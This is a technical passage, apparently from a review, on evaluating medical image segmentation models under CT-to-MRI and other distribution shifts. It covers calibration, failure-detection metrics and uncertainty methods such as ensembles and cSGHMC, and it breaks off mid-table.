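Voxel spacing matters because MRI slices are often thick. A kidney 110 mm long spans 55 slices at a spacing of 2 mm but only about 18 at 6 mm, so without resampling it would be squashed in the network's input. Hémon and colleagues resampled all their scans to 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.0 mm. They also excluded MRI scans acquired as front-to-back or side-to-side slabs, which left 391 of the 680 scans in one collection.

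Brightness scaling alone can invalidate a CT-to-MRI test. CT pipelines for soft organs commonly clip values to the range from −160 to 240 HU. In an MRI scan with values from 0 to 3,000, the same clipping would turn everything above 240 white, and most organs would disappear before the image reached the network. *T-Gated Adapter* (2026) avoids this by scaling each MRI scan between its own 1st and 99th percentiles. Even so, a 3D network trained on 30 CT scans reached a Dice score of only 0.224 on AMOS MRI. A model built on CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, reached 0.366 after training on the same scans. *T-Gated Adapter* attributes the improvement to CLIP's more general visual features, but the two models also differ in design, which could explain some or all of the gap.

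AMOS fails the fifth step because its creators did not disclose the MRI sequences. Häntze and colleagues found that results differed greatly between T1 and T2 scans, so a single Dice score for AMOS MRI is hard to interpret.

The last step is to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the scans. When Hémon and colleagues trained a 3D network on equal numbers of CT and MRI scans, it scored 0.863 on CT and 0.704 on MRI. A tester who saw only these scores might wrongly blame the gap on unfamiliar images. MRI may not be harder in general, because the patients and reference labels also differ. A network trained on MRI alone is a suitable comparison, but its score is not an upper limit. In *AMOS* (2022), training on both modalities instead of one raised the Dice score by 2.14 points out of 100 on MRI and 0.55 on CT.

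### Making artificial MRI from CT

A tester can translate labelled CT scans into artificial MRI scans and reuse the organ outlines, without collecting real MRI scans. The patients and organs stay the same, which isolates the change in appearance. But CT records how much tissue weakens X-rays, whereas MRI brightness depends on how the tissue's protons behave, so the translation network has to estimate that brightness from patterns learned in training.

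A common method trains three networks without paired scans. The first turns CT into MRI, the second classifies the result as real or artificial, and the third turns it back into CT. Training penalises the first network if the second classifies its images as artificial, or if the reconstructed CT scan differs from the original.

A translated image can look real and still show the wrong anatomy. If tumours are rare in the MRI training set, the first network may replace a tumour with healthy tissue. If they are common, it may add one. Translating back to CT is only a partial safeguard, because the first network can encode the missing tumour in a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The CT outlines would then be wrong for the translated image, and the test would penalise correct predictions. To check for this, an expert can outline a sample of the translated images without seeing the originals.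 Simple inversion carries much less risk, because it gives every brightness a new value without moving or inventing any edges. (The black background step did cause some artefacts in the air-filled lungs.)

Even a physics-based simulation can be too easy a test. Hémon and colleagues simulated cone-beam CT, which radiotherapy machines use to check a patient's position before treatment. Cone-beam CT measures the same property as ordinary CT, so they could calculate the X-ray projections directly. TotalSegmentator scored 0.741 on the simulated scans but 0.454 on 139 real ones. Some of this difference arose because the real scans showed different patients and body regions, and because TotalSegmentator's training data included the CT collection behind the simulations. Still, someone testing only on the simulated scans would have expected a far better result on real ones.

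### Measuring the distance between modalities

The distance measure in *MID* does not require running a segmentation model. A pretrained network converts each image and each organ outline into a list of numbers. The method then fits a Gaussian distribution to the reference collection P and another to the new collection Q, and calculates

$$\text{MID} = \lVert m_P - m_Q \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(S_P) + \text{Tr}(S_Q) - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{S_P S_Q}$$

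Here m is a collection's average, S is the covariance matrix that describes its spread, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages and the other three compare the spreads. The reference collection is 1,105 CT scans with outlines of six abdominal organs.

| New collection | MID |
|---|---|
| Held-out CT, same organs | 0.011 |
| MRI, same organs | 0.278 |
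| MRI of the prostate | 0.932 |
| MRI of the heart | 0.949 |

Changing the modality while keeping the organs raised the distance about 25-fold, and changing the organs as well more than tripled that. These comparisons can't show whether anatomy matters more than modality, because none of them changes the anatomy alone, as CT of the heart would. Subtracting 0.278 from 0.949 doesn't give the effect of anatomy either, because the two effects don't simply add up. The prostate figure may also be too high, because small collections inflate the measure and that one has only 64 pairs of image and outline.

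In a separate comparison of CT with AMOS MRI for the same six organs, most of the distance came from the images rather than the organ outlines. We would expect this if the contrast changes but the organ shapes stay the same.

The distance can be large even when the modality stays the same. For the pancreas alone, MID was 0.038 for held-out CT scans and 0.238 for CT scans from another collection. These figures cannot be compared directly with those in the table because the scale varies about tenfold between organs. MID also does not predict a loss of accuracy, since heart MRI is far from abdominal CT on this scale no matter how well a model segments the heart.

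### X-rays as a new modality for a vision-language model

In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) compared a modality shift directly with artificial corruption. They used LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images, and SLAKE, a collection of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. They fine-tuned the model on 3,448 questions about CT and MRI slices, then tested it on 689 further questions about CT and MRI and 1,779 about X-rays.

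For the comparison, they altered each CT and MRI test image with at least one of blur, brightness changes or noise, at three strengths. Only the closed questions listed the possible answers. A language model, Gemma, judged the answers, scoring those to open questions from 1 to 5. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test images | Closed questions, accuracy | Open questions, score |
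|---|---|---|
| CT and MRI, unaltered | 0.85 | 4.36 |
| CT and MRI, low corruption | 0.83 | 4.25 |
| CT and MRI, medium corruption | 0.79 | 4.06 |
| CT and MRI, high corruption | 0.74 | 3.84 |
| X-ray | 0.64 | 3.46 |

Kahl and colleagues also report relative robustness, the score under shift divided by the ordinary score. For closed questions, it was 0.94 under medium corruption and 0.75 on X-rays. For open questions, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.79. Even high corruption lowered performance less than the new modality did. They conclude that artificial corruption does not capture the difficulty of realistic shifts.

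However, the X-rays came with their own questions, whereas the corrupted images kept the original ones. Kahl and colleagues also trained a version of the model that received no images. Its score on open questions fell from 3.27 to 1.94, a larger drop than with images. A change of image cannot affect a model that receives none, so the X-ray questions or their answers must have differed too. On closed questions, the version without images fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the version with images. The change of images may therefore explain more of the drop on closed questions, although a model already close to guessing cannot fall far.

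Although the fine-tuning data contained no X-rays, the general-purpose model LLaVA could already answer 75% of the closed X-ray questions correctly before any fine-tuning on SLAKE. Fine-tuning on CT and MRI reduced this to between 48% and 68%, depending on which of four methods was used. For this model, part of the problem was that fine-tuning had damaged an existing ability.

When the researchers instead trained on CT and X-ray and tested on MRI, performance fell more on open questions than on closed ones, the reverse of the original result. They attribute this to how closely the test questions resembled those in training. The experiment is good evidence that testing with mild corruption can make a model look safer than it is, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a new modality. X-rays also differ from CT in more than contrast, because they flatten the body into one image in which organs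 overlap.

### Whether the test is realistic

No clinic would use a CT model on MRI scans. Scanners record the modality in the image file, so a CT product can reject an MRI scan with a simple check. For a product with this check, a Dice score of 0.2 on MRI is weak evidence of how well it works in everyday use.

The modality check can fail, however, because scans can be sent to the wrong program and some file formats common in research do not store the modality. In these cases, whether the model signals a problem matters more than its Dice score. A general-purpose model accepts any image a user uploads, whatever the modality, so an untested modality is a real gap in its testing.

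Some researchers also apply CT models to MRI deliberately. Häntze and colleagues did this to get rough outlines for people to correct, because TotalSegmentator covered 117 structures on CT, while the broadest MRI network covered only 62. Others adapt a CT network with a little MRI training. *Parameter-Efficient pretrained-CT-to-MRI Transfer for Rectal Cancer Segmentation* (2026) reports that this preserved accuracy on rectal cancer scans from one hospital, and that one variant had better calibration than the others, so models with similar Dice scores can differ in calibration.

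Radiotherapy clinics face a milder modality shift every day, from planning CT to cone-beam CT. In 40 patients with pancreatic cancer, TotalSegmentator's Dice score for the stomach and bowel fell from 0.828 on the planning CT to 0.634 on the cone-beam scans taken during treatment. Hémon and colleagues note that organs had also moved between the scans. For a CT model in a radiotherapy department, cone-beam CT is a more useful test than MRI.

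### Training on both modalities

Hémon and colleagues measured the effect of MRI training by adding training data in stages. Networks trained on CT alone, or on CT and cone-beam CT, scored at most 0.22 on MRI. Adding 624 MRI scans made MRI segmentation possible and lowered scores on the other two modalities by at most 0.012. Their main network, which had the same design but trained longer on all three modalities, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on four MRI test sets. The failure on MRI was therefore mostly due to a lack of MRI training examples. Once a network has trained on MRI, testing it on other MRI scans no longer involves a modality shift, but it may still involve an acquisition shift.

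They also examined the networks' internal features by taking a point on a CT scan and searching an aligned scan of the same patient for the point with the most similar features. With the network trained only on CT, the match was typically about 2 mm from the correct place on cone-beam CT but 44 mm away on MRI, compared with 68 mm expected by chance. Adding MRI training cut the error on MRI to about 3 mm. Only 11 patients had paired MRI scans, but the difference is very large.

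Finally, they tried to find failed outlines without a reference, counting a structure as failed if its Dice score was below 0.7. Five versions of the network, each trained on a different part of the data, segmented every scan. The failure score for a structure c was the average disagreement u(v) over the region R_c that the network had marked as that structure:

$$\bar{u}_c = \frac{1}{|R_c|} \sum_{v \in R_c} u(v)$$

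If the network misses an organ completely, R_c is empty and the formula is undefined. This happened to 75 structures with one network design and 88 with the other. The researchers left these out when they calculated how well the score detected failures, and reported them separately.

Completely missed organs were only about 2 to 3% of all failures, because the networks had been trained on MRI. With a network trained only on CT, they could be the majority. On unaltered T1 scans, TotalSegmentator found nothing but the colon. A score that covers only the organs found would leave out almost all of its failures and could still look excellent. A tester should count each completely missed organ as a Dice score of 0 and report the number of missed organs. A clinic has no reference segmentation, but it can list the organs that a scan should contain and flag any that are absent from the prediction.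 This will raise some false alarms, for example when a patient has had a kidney removed.

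## Scoring accuracy, calibration and failure detection

A clinic has no reference outline to compare a segmentation with, so a warning that it may be wrong has to come from the model's uncertainty. A tester has to check both whether the stated probabilities are right on average (calibration) and whether uncertainty is higher where the model is wrong (failure detection), because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, list the lack of standard measures among the reasons studies of uncertainty are hard to compare.

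### Calibration error, Brier score and negative log-likelihood

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin B, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B) - \text{confidence}(B)\bigr|$$

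Suppose a network labels 100 voxels. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 54 right (90%). It is 70% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy on average. This network is right about 78 voxels in 100, so if it gave every voxel a confidence of 0.78, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the errors. Background voxels can also hide poor calibration around a lesion. Suppose a scan has 900 easy background voxels, where the network is 99% confident and 99% right, and 100 voxels around a lesion, where it is 90% confident but only 50% right. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which looks excellent. Calculating ECE only in and around the lesion would reveal the overconfidence there.

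The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood need no bins. If p_ik is the probability that the model gives to label k for prediction i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_{i,\text{correct}}$$

Lower is better for both. The table gives the scores for one prediction with two possible labels. (Some papers count only one of the two labels, which halves the Brier score.)

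| Probability given to the correct label | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 6.91 |

The Brier score and log-likelihood both depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so if either gets worse under a shift, the tester has to check accuracy and ECE to find out why. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, whereas the log-likelihood penalty has no limit, so a few voxels with almost no probability on the correct label can dominate the average log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is therefore sensitive to silent failures, but also to a few mistakes in the reference labels.

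### Whether calibration fitted to clean images survives

A low expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images does not reliably indicate a low ECE on unfamiliar ones. In *Training-only ultrasound-specific augmentation for ovarian tumor segmentation across B-mode and contrast-enhanced ultrasound*, a network trained on ordinary ultrasound images had an ECE of 0.039 on similar images and 0.314 on contrast-enhanced images. The Dice score fell from 0.750 to 0.468. Ultrasound-specific augmentation lowered the ECE on contrast-enhanced images only slightly, to 0.297.

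The simplest way to correct a model's confidence after training is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If the raw outputs for two labels are 4 and 0, the model's confidence in the first label is 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images, which are normally in-distribution.

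*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tests whether such corrections still work on shifted images. The researchers trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, four of them medical (mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides), with real shifts such as a change of scanner or staining protocol. They fitted each correction twice, once using only clean images from the task and once adding unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten clean images. They assigned equal probability to every label for each texture.

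The versions fitted with textures had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. After accounting for textures, the researchers found that the choice of correction method made no significant difference. Calibration fitted only to clean images is therefore partly lost under shift, and adding textures is a simple way to improve it.

Adding the textures made calibration worse on familiar images in several tasks. Temperature scaling can adjust only the temperature T, and the textures raise it, which lowers the model's confidence on every image. This helps where the model is overconfident but makes calibration worse where its confidence was already right. The textures also often made calibration worse when the researchers averaged three networks. For these averaged networks, the best approach under shift was to scale each network on clean images and then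 average. All of these tasks are classification, so the findings may not apply to voxel-level predictions.

Better calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to find. With two labels, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so the same voxels remain the least certain. With three or more labels, the order can change somewhat. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* confirms the two-label result for a network that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs. Temperature scaling did not change the network's ability to identify wrong pixels, and ECE rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043 with Monte Carlo dropout. This rise is weak evidence against the method, because the temperature was fitted on only four images.

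### Error-detection AUROC

Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

It rewards a good ordering and ignores the size of the uncertainties.

The retinal study, which degraded 20 test images mildly and then strongly, shows what a change in this number means in practice. A person could use the uncertainty to check only the most uncertain quarter of each image's pixels. The study reports how much this lowers the error rate among the remaining pixels, and the last row of the table converts that into the share of all errors that the person would see.

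| | Unaltered | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.186 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| Fall in error rate after checking | 45.6% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of errors in the checked quarter | 59% | 31% | 44% |

A Dice score of 0.186 means the traced vessels barely overlap the real ones, so someone would have to trace them again. An AUROC of 0.655 means a randomly chosen wrong pixel is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one about two times in three. Even so, a person checking the most uncertain quarter of pixels would miss more than half of the errors. Under the mild shift, the same check would find 31% of the errors, compared with 25% for a random quarter.

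The study emphasises that the uncertainty score's AUROC fell by only 14% while Dice fell by 75%. This comparison understates the score's decline, because a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. The margin above 0.5 shrank by about 42%. That figure is rough, since AUROC on unaltered images varied between 0.71 and 0.83 depending on how the researcher split the training data. The study's results were more encouraging on two other public collections of retinal photographs, where Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73 but AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

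AUROC also does not reflect how rare failures are. Suppose 1 scan in 100 fails, and an alarm catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of good scans. It raises 11 false alarms for every failure it catches. If half of all scans failed, the same alarm would raise one false alarm for every nine failures caught, with the same AUROC. *Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common failures are.

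### Risk and coverage for five scans

For whole scans, AUROC needs a cut-off, such as a Dice score below 0.6, and then treats a score of 0.59 the same as a score of 0. Risk-coverage analysis avoids the cut-off. Zenk and colleagues define a scan's risk as 1 minus its Dice score. The tester accepts scans in order of confidence, most confident first, and after each one records two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{scans accepted}}{\text{all scans}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \text{average risk of the accepted scans}$$

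| Scan | Confidence | Dice | Risk | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 40% | 0.12 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% | 0.14 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.23 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 100% | 0.34 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the last column, here 0.186. Lower is better, and 0.186 is the lowest possible value for these five outlines because the confidences rank them correctly from best to worst.

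Swapping the confidences of A and E makes the model most confident in its worst outline. The selective risks become 0.78, 0.46, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, and the AURC rises to 0.469. Accepting the scans in random order would give 0.34 on average, so ranking them by this confidence score is worse than ordering them at random. With the same outlines, a clinic that accepted the four scans with the highest confidence would have had a mean Dice of 0.77 before the swap and 0.60 after it.

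A rank correlation between confidence and Dice can miss differences in how serious ranking errors are. Zenk and colleagues describe four scans with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, where confidence falls as risk rises. Swapping the confidence ranks of the first two scans lowers the correlation as much as swapping those of the last two. But the first swap makes the model most confident about a poor outline, while the second only reverses two bad outlines of nearly equal quality. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rises from 0.335 to 0.435 with the first swap and to 0.336 with the second.

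AURC also depends on how good the outlines are, which AUROC ignores. A weak network whose confidences rank its errors perfectly has an AUROC of 1, yet a hospital may be better off with a stronger network that ranks its errors less well. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two classifiers are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve. If their accuracies differ, the two curves can favor different classifiers. Accuracy almost always changes under shift, so a tester who sees AURC rise should compare it with the values for random and perfect orderings of the same scans to see whether the outlines or the confidences got worse.

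*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with the highest confidence. In the example, the most confident scan enters all five averages and counts about 11 times as much as the least confident one. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the total risk of the accepted scans by the number of all scans, which reduces the ratio to 5. Swapping A and E raises AUGRC from 0.135 to 0.244, a smaller increase than for AURC. Confident errors are the most dangerous kind, so some extra weight seems right, but a clinic that accepts 90% of scans has little reason to care which of them ranks first. Reporting the mean Dice at the coverage the clinic intends to use, as the cellular automata study does for 90%, avoids having to choose a weighting.

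Software can also miscalculate the area under the risk-coverage curve. Networks often assign many predictions a confidence of exactly 1, and some programs accept these one at a time in arbitrary order, which adds noise. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends accepting tied predictions together. It also found a program in which the risk dropped to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods with many predictions tied at the highest confidence.

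### From voxel uncertainties to one score per scan

A segmentation network gives an uncertainty for every voxel, but the decision to accept or check usually concerns the whole scan. The obvious summary is the average over all voxels, and it can put scans in the wrong order. Take two scans of a million voxels each, in which the network has an entropy of 0.001 wherever it is sure:

- In the first, it is completely unsure about a lesion of 500 voxels, with an entropy of 0.69. The average over the scan is 0.0013.
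- In the second, it outlines a large round organ of 268,000 voxels correctly, but is slightly unsure along the edge, with an entropy of 0.3 at 20,000 voxels. The average is 0.0070.

The good outline of the organ looks five times as uncertain as the doubtful outline of the lesion. Nearly a million background voxels dilute the lesion's uncertainty, while the organ's uncertainty score is high because a large object has a long edge, where even experts differ by a voxel or so.

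Averaging only over the voxels that the network marked, as Hémon and colleagues do, corrects the order, giving 0.69 for the lesion and about 0.02 for the organ. But it leaves out any part of a lesion that the network missed. Zenk and colleagues compare two other remedies. One ignores a band four voxels wide along the edge of the prediction. The other slides a block, 10 voxels on each side, through the scan and keeps the value of the least confident block. In the example, a block around the lesion would average about 0.35 and a block on the organ's edge about 0.03. *Better than Average* (2026) notes that averages of single pixels also ignore where the uncertainty lies, so uncertain pixels scattered along edges score the same as a solid uncertain patch. It proposes scores that account for the arrangement.

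A different approach skips the uncertainty map and compares finished outlines. If M networks, or M runs of one network with dropout, produce the outlines P₁ to P_M, the pairwise Dice is the average over all pairs:

$$\text{pairwise Dice} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{Dice}(P_i, P_j)$$

If three networks each mark 100 voxels, and the pairs share 90, 80 and 75 of them, their mean pairwise Dice score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.82. Background that the networks agree on doesn't affect this score. A one-voxel disagreement along the edge lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one, but the true Dice score has the same bias, so this matters little when Dice is also the measure of risk.

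Pairwise Dice, which measures how closely the outlines from different networks overlap, was the most consistent score in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, but it cannot detect an error that all the outlines share. If every network misses a tumour, all the outlines are empty and the formula gives 0/0. Some software may count this as perfect agreement and give the scan the highest confidence score, so testers should check how their software handles empty outlines.

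A single ordinary network gives only one tumor outline per scan. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) gets several by replacing the average and spread of the network's internal features with those from various training scans, then sends the scans whose outlines change most for review.

### Why high entropy on shifted images is not enough

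A model's predictions can be uncertain but correct, so a rise in average entropy on shifted images does not by itself show that a method detects failures. Many papers still treat it as success. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) applied ten image changes to 1,051 slices of abdominal CT. None changed the mean Dice score by as much as 0.01, and blur improved it slightly. Only 7 of the unaltered slices scored below 0.5. If a similar number did so after each change, a reviewer using a method that flagged every altered slice would have to check about 150 slices for each failure.

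Entropy can also rise without getting better at locating errors. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, disagreement among three networks rose by about 23% under a severe bias field and 31% under severe blur, while a single network's confidence barely changed. Disagreement was therefore the better sign that the scans had changed. But error-detection AUROC fell from about 0.87 to 0.86, so the extra disagreement did not help find the misclassified voxels.

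Conversely, AUROC and AURC do not reflect a general rise in uncertainty. Suppose a clinic checks every scan with a confidence below 0.75. Of the five scans in the example, it would check D and E, which is ideal. If a new scanner lowers every confidence by 0.25 and leaves the outlines unchanged, the scans keep the same order, so AUROC and AURC stay the same. But all five scans now fall below the threshold, so the model saves the clinic no work. A test under shift should therefore also report how many scans a threshold set on in-distribution data would flag, and how many failures it would miss.

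### Detecting a shift and detecting a failure

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying scans that differ from the training data, while failure detection means identifying poor predictions. A method can be good at one but not the other. When Zenk and colleagues re-tested the distance-based method of González and colleagues, it was the best on most datasets at recognising shifted scans but was not among the best at finding failures.

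In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on ten kinds of image change, each at three strengths. Two alarms compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images, one using the network's internal features and the other its raw outputs for five findings. Across the 60 combinations of classifier, image change and strength, the feature alarm went off in 97% and the output alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, both went off in 3 to 7% of tests.

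The feature alarm looks far better, until one asks what it detects. Each classifier ends with a simple step that turns 1,024 features h into outputs z:

$$z = Wh + b$$

If a change δ to the features h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. Badea and colleagues added such changes at three strengths for each classifier. The feature alarm went off in all six cases and the output alarm in none. The feature alarm correctly detected a change, but that change could not have harmed any diagnosis.

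The control change was within the size range of the ordinary image changes, as measured by the alarm, although no scanner would produce a change that was so perfectly harmless. For the typical image change, about 87% of the movement in the features (measured by squared distance) was also in directions that had no effect on the five outputs. The feature alarm could also miss changes that did matter. In a follow-up with two other networks, the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs. The larger shifts made the Brier score worse and set off the output alarm every time, but they did not set off the feature alarm.

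Calibration improved under shift in 22 of the 60 combinations, as measured by ECE. The signal that best predicted harm depended on how harm was defined. The average change in output probabilities predicted the rise in Brier score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise. For loss of AUC, the same signal did worse than guessing the average, and a comparison of features did best.

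Both main classifiers were weak on these X-rays. Their AUCs were 0.733 and 0.714, below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. This limits what the predictions of harm can show. It does not affect the control, which follows from the algebra and gave the same result in the follow-up networks, whose AUCs were 0.765 and 0.772. All the image changes were artificial, so the alarm rates may differ at a real hospital.

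Hospitals should respond differently to the two alarms. If only the features have changed, staff should look for a new scanner, altered settings or a preprocessing fault. Badea and colleagues advise against withdrawing or recalibrating the model on that evidence alone. They would wait for a sign in its outputs or for labels that show its accuracy has fallen.

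## Why uncertainty methods respond differently to the same shift

On the blurred hippocampus scans, Monte Carlo dropout and cSGHMC gave high entropy, while the single network and the deep ensemble still gave confident predictions. Javanbakhat and colleagues used the same type of network and the same training scans for all four methods. The methods differ in how they train the network and how many versions of it contribute to a prediction.

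### Four ways to produce an uncertainty score

Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the training labels. Many sets of weights fit the training scans about equally well but give different outputs on an unfamiliar scan. Ideally, a prediction would average the outputs of all these sets, giving the most probable sets the most influence. This average is impossible to compute for a large network, so each method uses one set or a small sample of sets.

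The single-network baseline uses one set of weights. The developer trains a network, runs it once on each scan and calculates the entropy of its output at every voxel. Papers call this baseline MAP, for maximum a posteriori, because training with a penalty on large weights amounts to looking for the most probable weights.

Monte Carlo dropout also trains one network, but switches off random units at every training step. It keeps doing this during testing, so 20 runs on the same scan give 20 slightly different outputs. A deep ensemble gets its 20 outputs from 20 networks, each trained from different random starting weights. cSGHMC gets them by saving the network at 20 points during one long training run. For all three methods, Javanbakhat and colleagues average the 20 outputs and take the entropy of the average.

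Each entropy map is then reduced to one score per scan by averaging over the voxels that either the network or the reference segmentation marks as part of a structure. This stops the background from diluting the score, but a clinic couldn't calculate the score because it has no reference segmentation.

The table gives the costs for the hippocampus scans. An epoch is normally one pass through the training data.

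| Method | Training epochs | Networks to store | Runs per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 20 × 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| cSGHMC | 1,200 | 20 | 20 |

In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, one training run took about 29 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Twenty networks would take about 24 days on the same machine, and the study used three to save computing time. An ensemble's networks can train in parallel on several machines, whereas cSGHMC must run its cycles in order. Running the networks takes much less time than training them. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, three networks took 1.06 seconds per scan.

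### The cSGHMC update and its learning-rate cycle

Ordinary training moves the weights downhill on the loss until they settle. cSGHMC also gives them a velocity, random kicks and a learning rate (step size) that repeatedly falls and jumps back up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, write step k as

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + v_{k-1}$$

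$$v_k = (1-\eta)\,v_{k-1} - \alpha_k \nabla \tilde U(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2(\eta - \hat\gamma)\,\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon_k$$

Each step moves the weights θ by the current velocity v. The new velocity is a fraction 1 − η of the old one, minus the gradient of Ũ times the learning rate α, plus random noise. Ũ is the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. The noise is a standard Gaussian random number ε, scaled to match the friction η. Estimating the gradient from a small batch of scans already adds some noise, so the formula subtracts an estimate of it, γ̂.

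The learning rate follows a cosine curve. If r is the fraction of the current cycle that is complete, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\bigl[\cos(\pi r_k) + 1\bigr]$$

For the hippocampus, Javanbakhat and colleagues started each 50-epoch cycle at a learning rate of α₀ = 0.1. The rate therefore falls to 0.085 after a quarter of the cycle, 0.05 at the halfway point, 0.015 after three quarters and almost zero at the end, then returns to 0.1. The large steps at the start of a cycle push the weights away from their previous solution, and the smaller steps later let them settle into another. Zhang and colleagues add random noise only when they start to collect samples, after the early exploratory part of the cycle. Javanbakhat and colleagues trained for 1,200 epochs, or 24 cycles. They discarded the first four cycles and saved one network from each of the other 20.

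Without the random noise, the cSGHMC update is ordinary gradient descent with momentum, as Zhao, Tourais and colleagues (2024) show in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, so a developer can easily add it to existing training code. Zhao and colleagues ran three cycles within the 1,000 epochs they allowed for a single network, and saved many networks from each cycle.

### Cross-validation ensembles

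Many papers that report a deep ensemble instead used networks trained for cross-validation. By default, nnU-Net divides the labelled scans into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part left out. This five-fold cross-validation is mainly meant to estimate accuracy, but because the five networks already exist, researchers often use their disagreement as an uncertainty score, as Hémon and colleagues did.

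The networks in a deep ensemble all train on the same scans, so their predictions differ only because of randomness in training. In a cross-validation ensemble, predictions also differ because each network trains without a different fold of the scans. Suppose there are five networks, and a rare kind of tumour appears in five training scans, all in the same fold. One network never trains on such a tumour, so its predictions about it may differ from the others', even though a network trained on all the scans would have learned it.

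*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten said they used a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used cross-validation. The paper then compared five networks trained each way on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina. Dice scores were nearly the same, but calibration error was 0.19 to 0.20 with cross-validation and 0.17 to 0.18 with deep ensembles. Deep ensembles also had a slightly lower area under the risk-coverage curve on all three datasets (for example, 0.044 instead of 0.046 on CT), but none of these differences was statistically significant, so the evidence that they detect failures better is weaker than the evidence that they are better calibrated.

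Each network in the deep ensembles was trained on all the available scans, while each cross-validation network was trained on only 80% of them, so some of the deep ensembles' gain in calibration may come from the extra data. Under shift, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better. The shifted test sets had 4, 23 and 95 images, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Kirscher and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of ensemble they used, which matters most when comparing results between papers.

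### Samples from several solutions or around one

Training is often pictured as a landscape in which height is the loss and each valley is a group of similar solutions. Monte Carlo dropout samples around the bottom of one valley, while deep ensembles and cSGHMC are meant to reach several. Networks from the same valley tend to make the same predictions, including the same mistakes. Networks from different valleys agree on the training scans because they were trained on the same labels, but training doesn't require them to agree on a scan unlike any of these. Their disagreement on such a scan can serve as a warning.

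The table gives an example in which two groups of three networks assess the same tumour voxel. For each group, it lists the networks' probabilities of tumour, the entropy of their average, and their variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average.

| | Probability of tumour | Average | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
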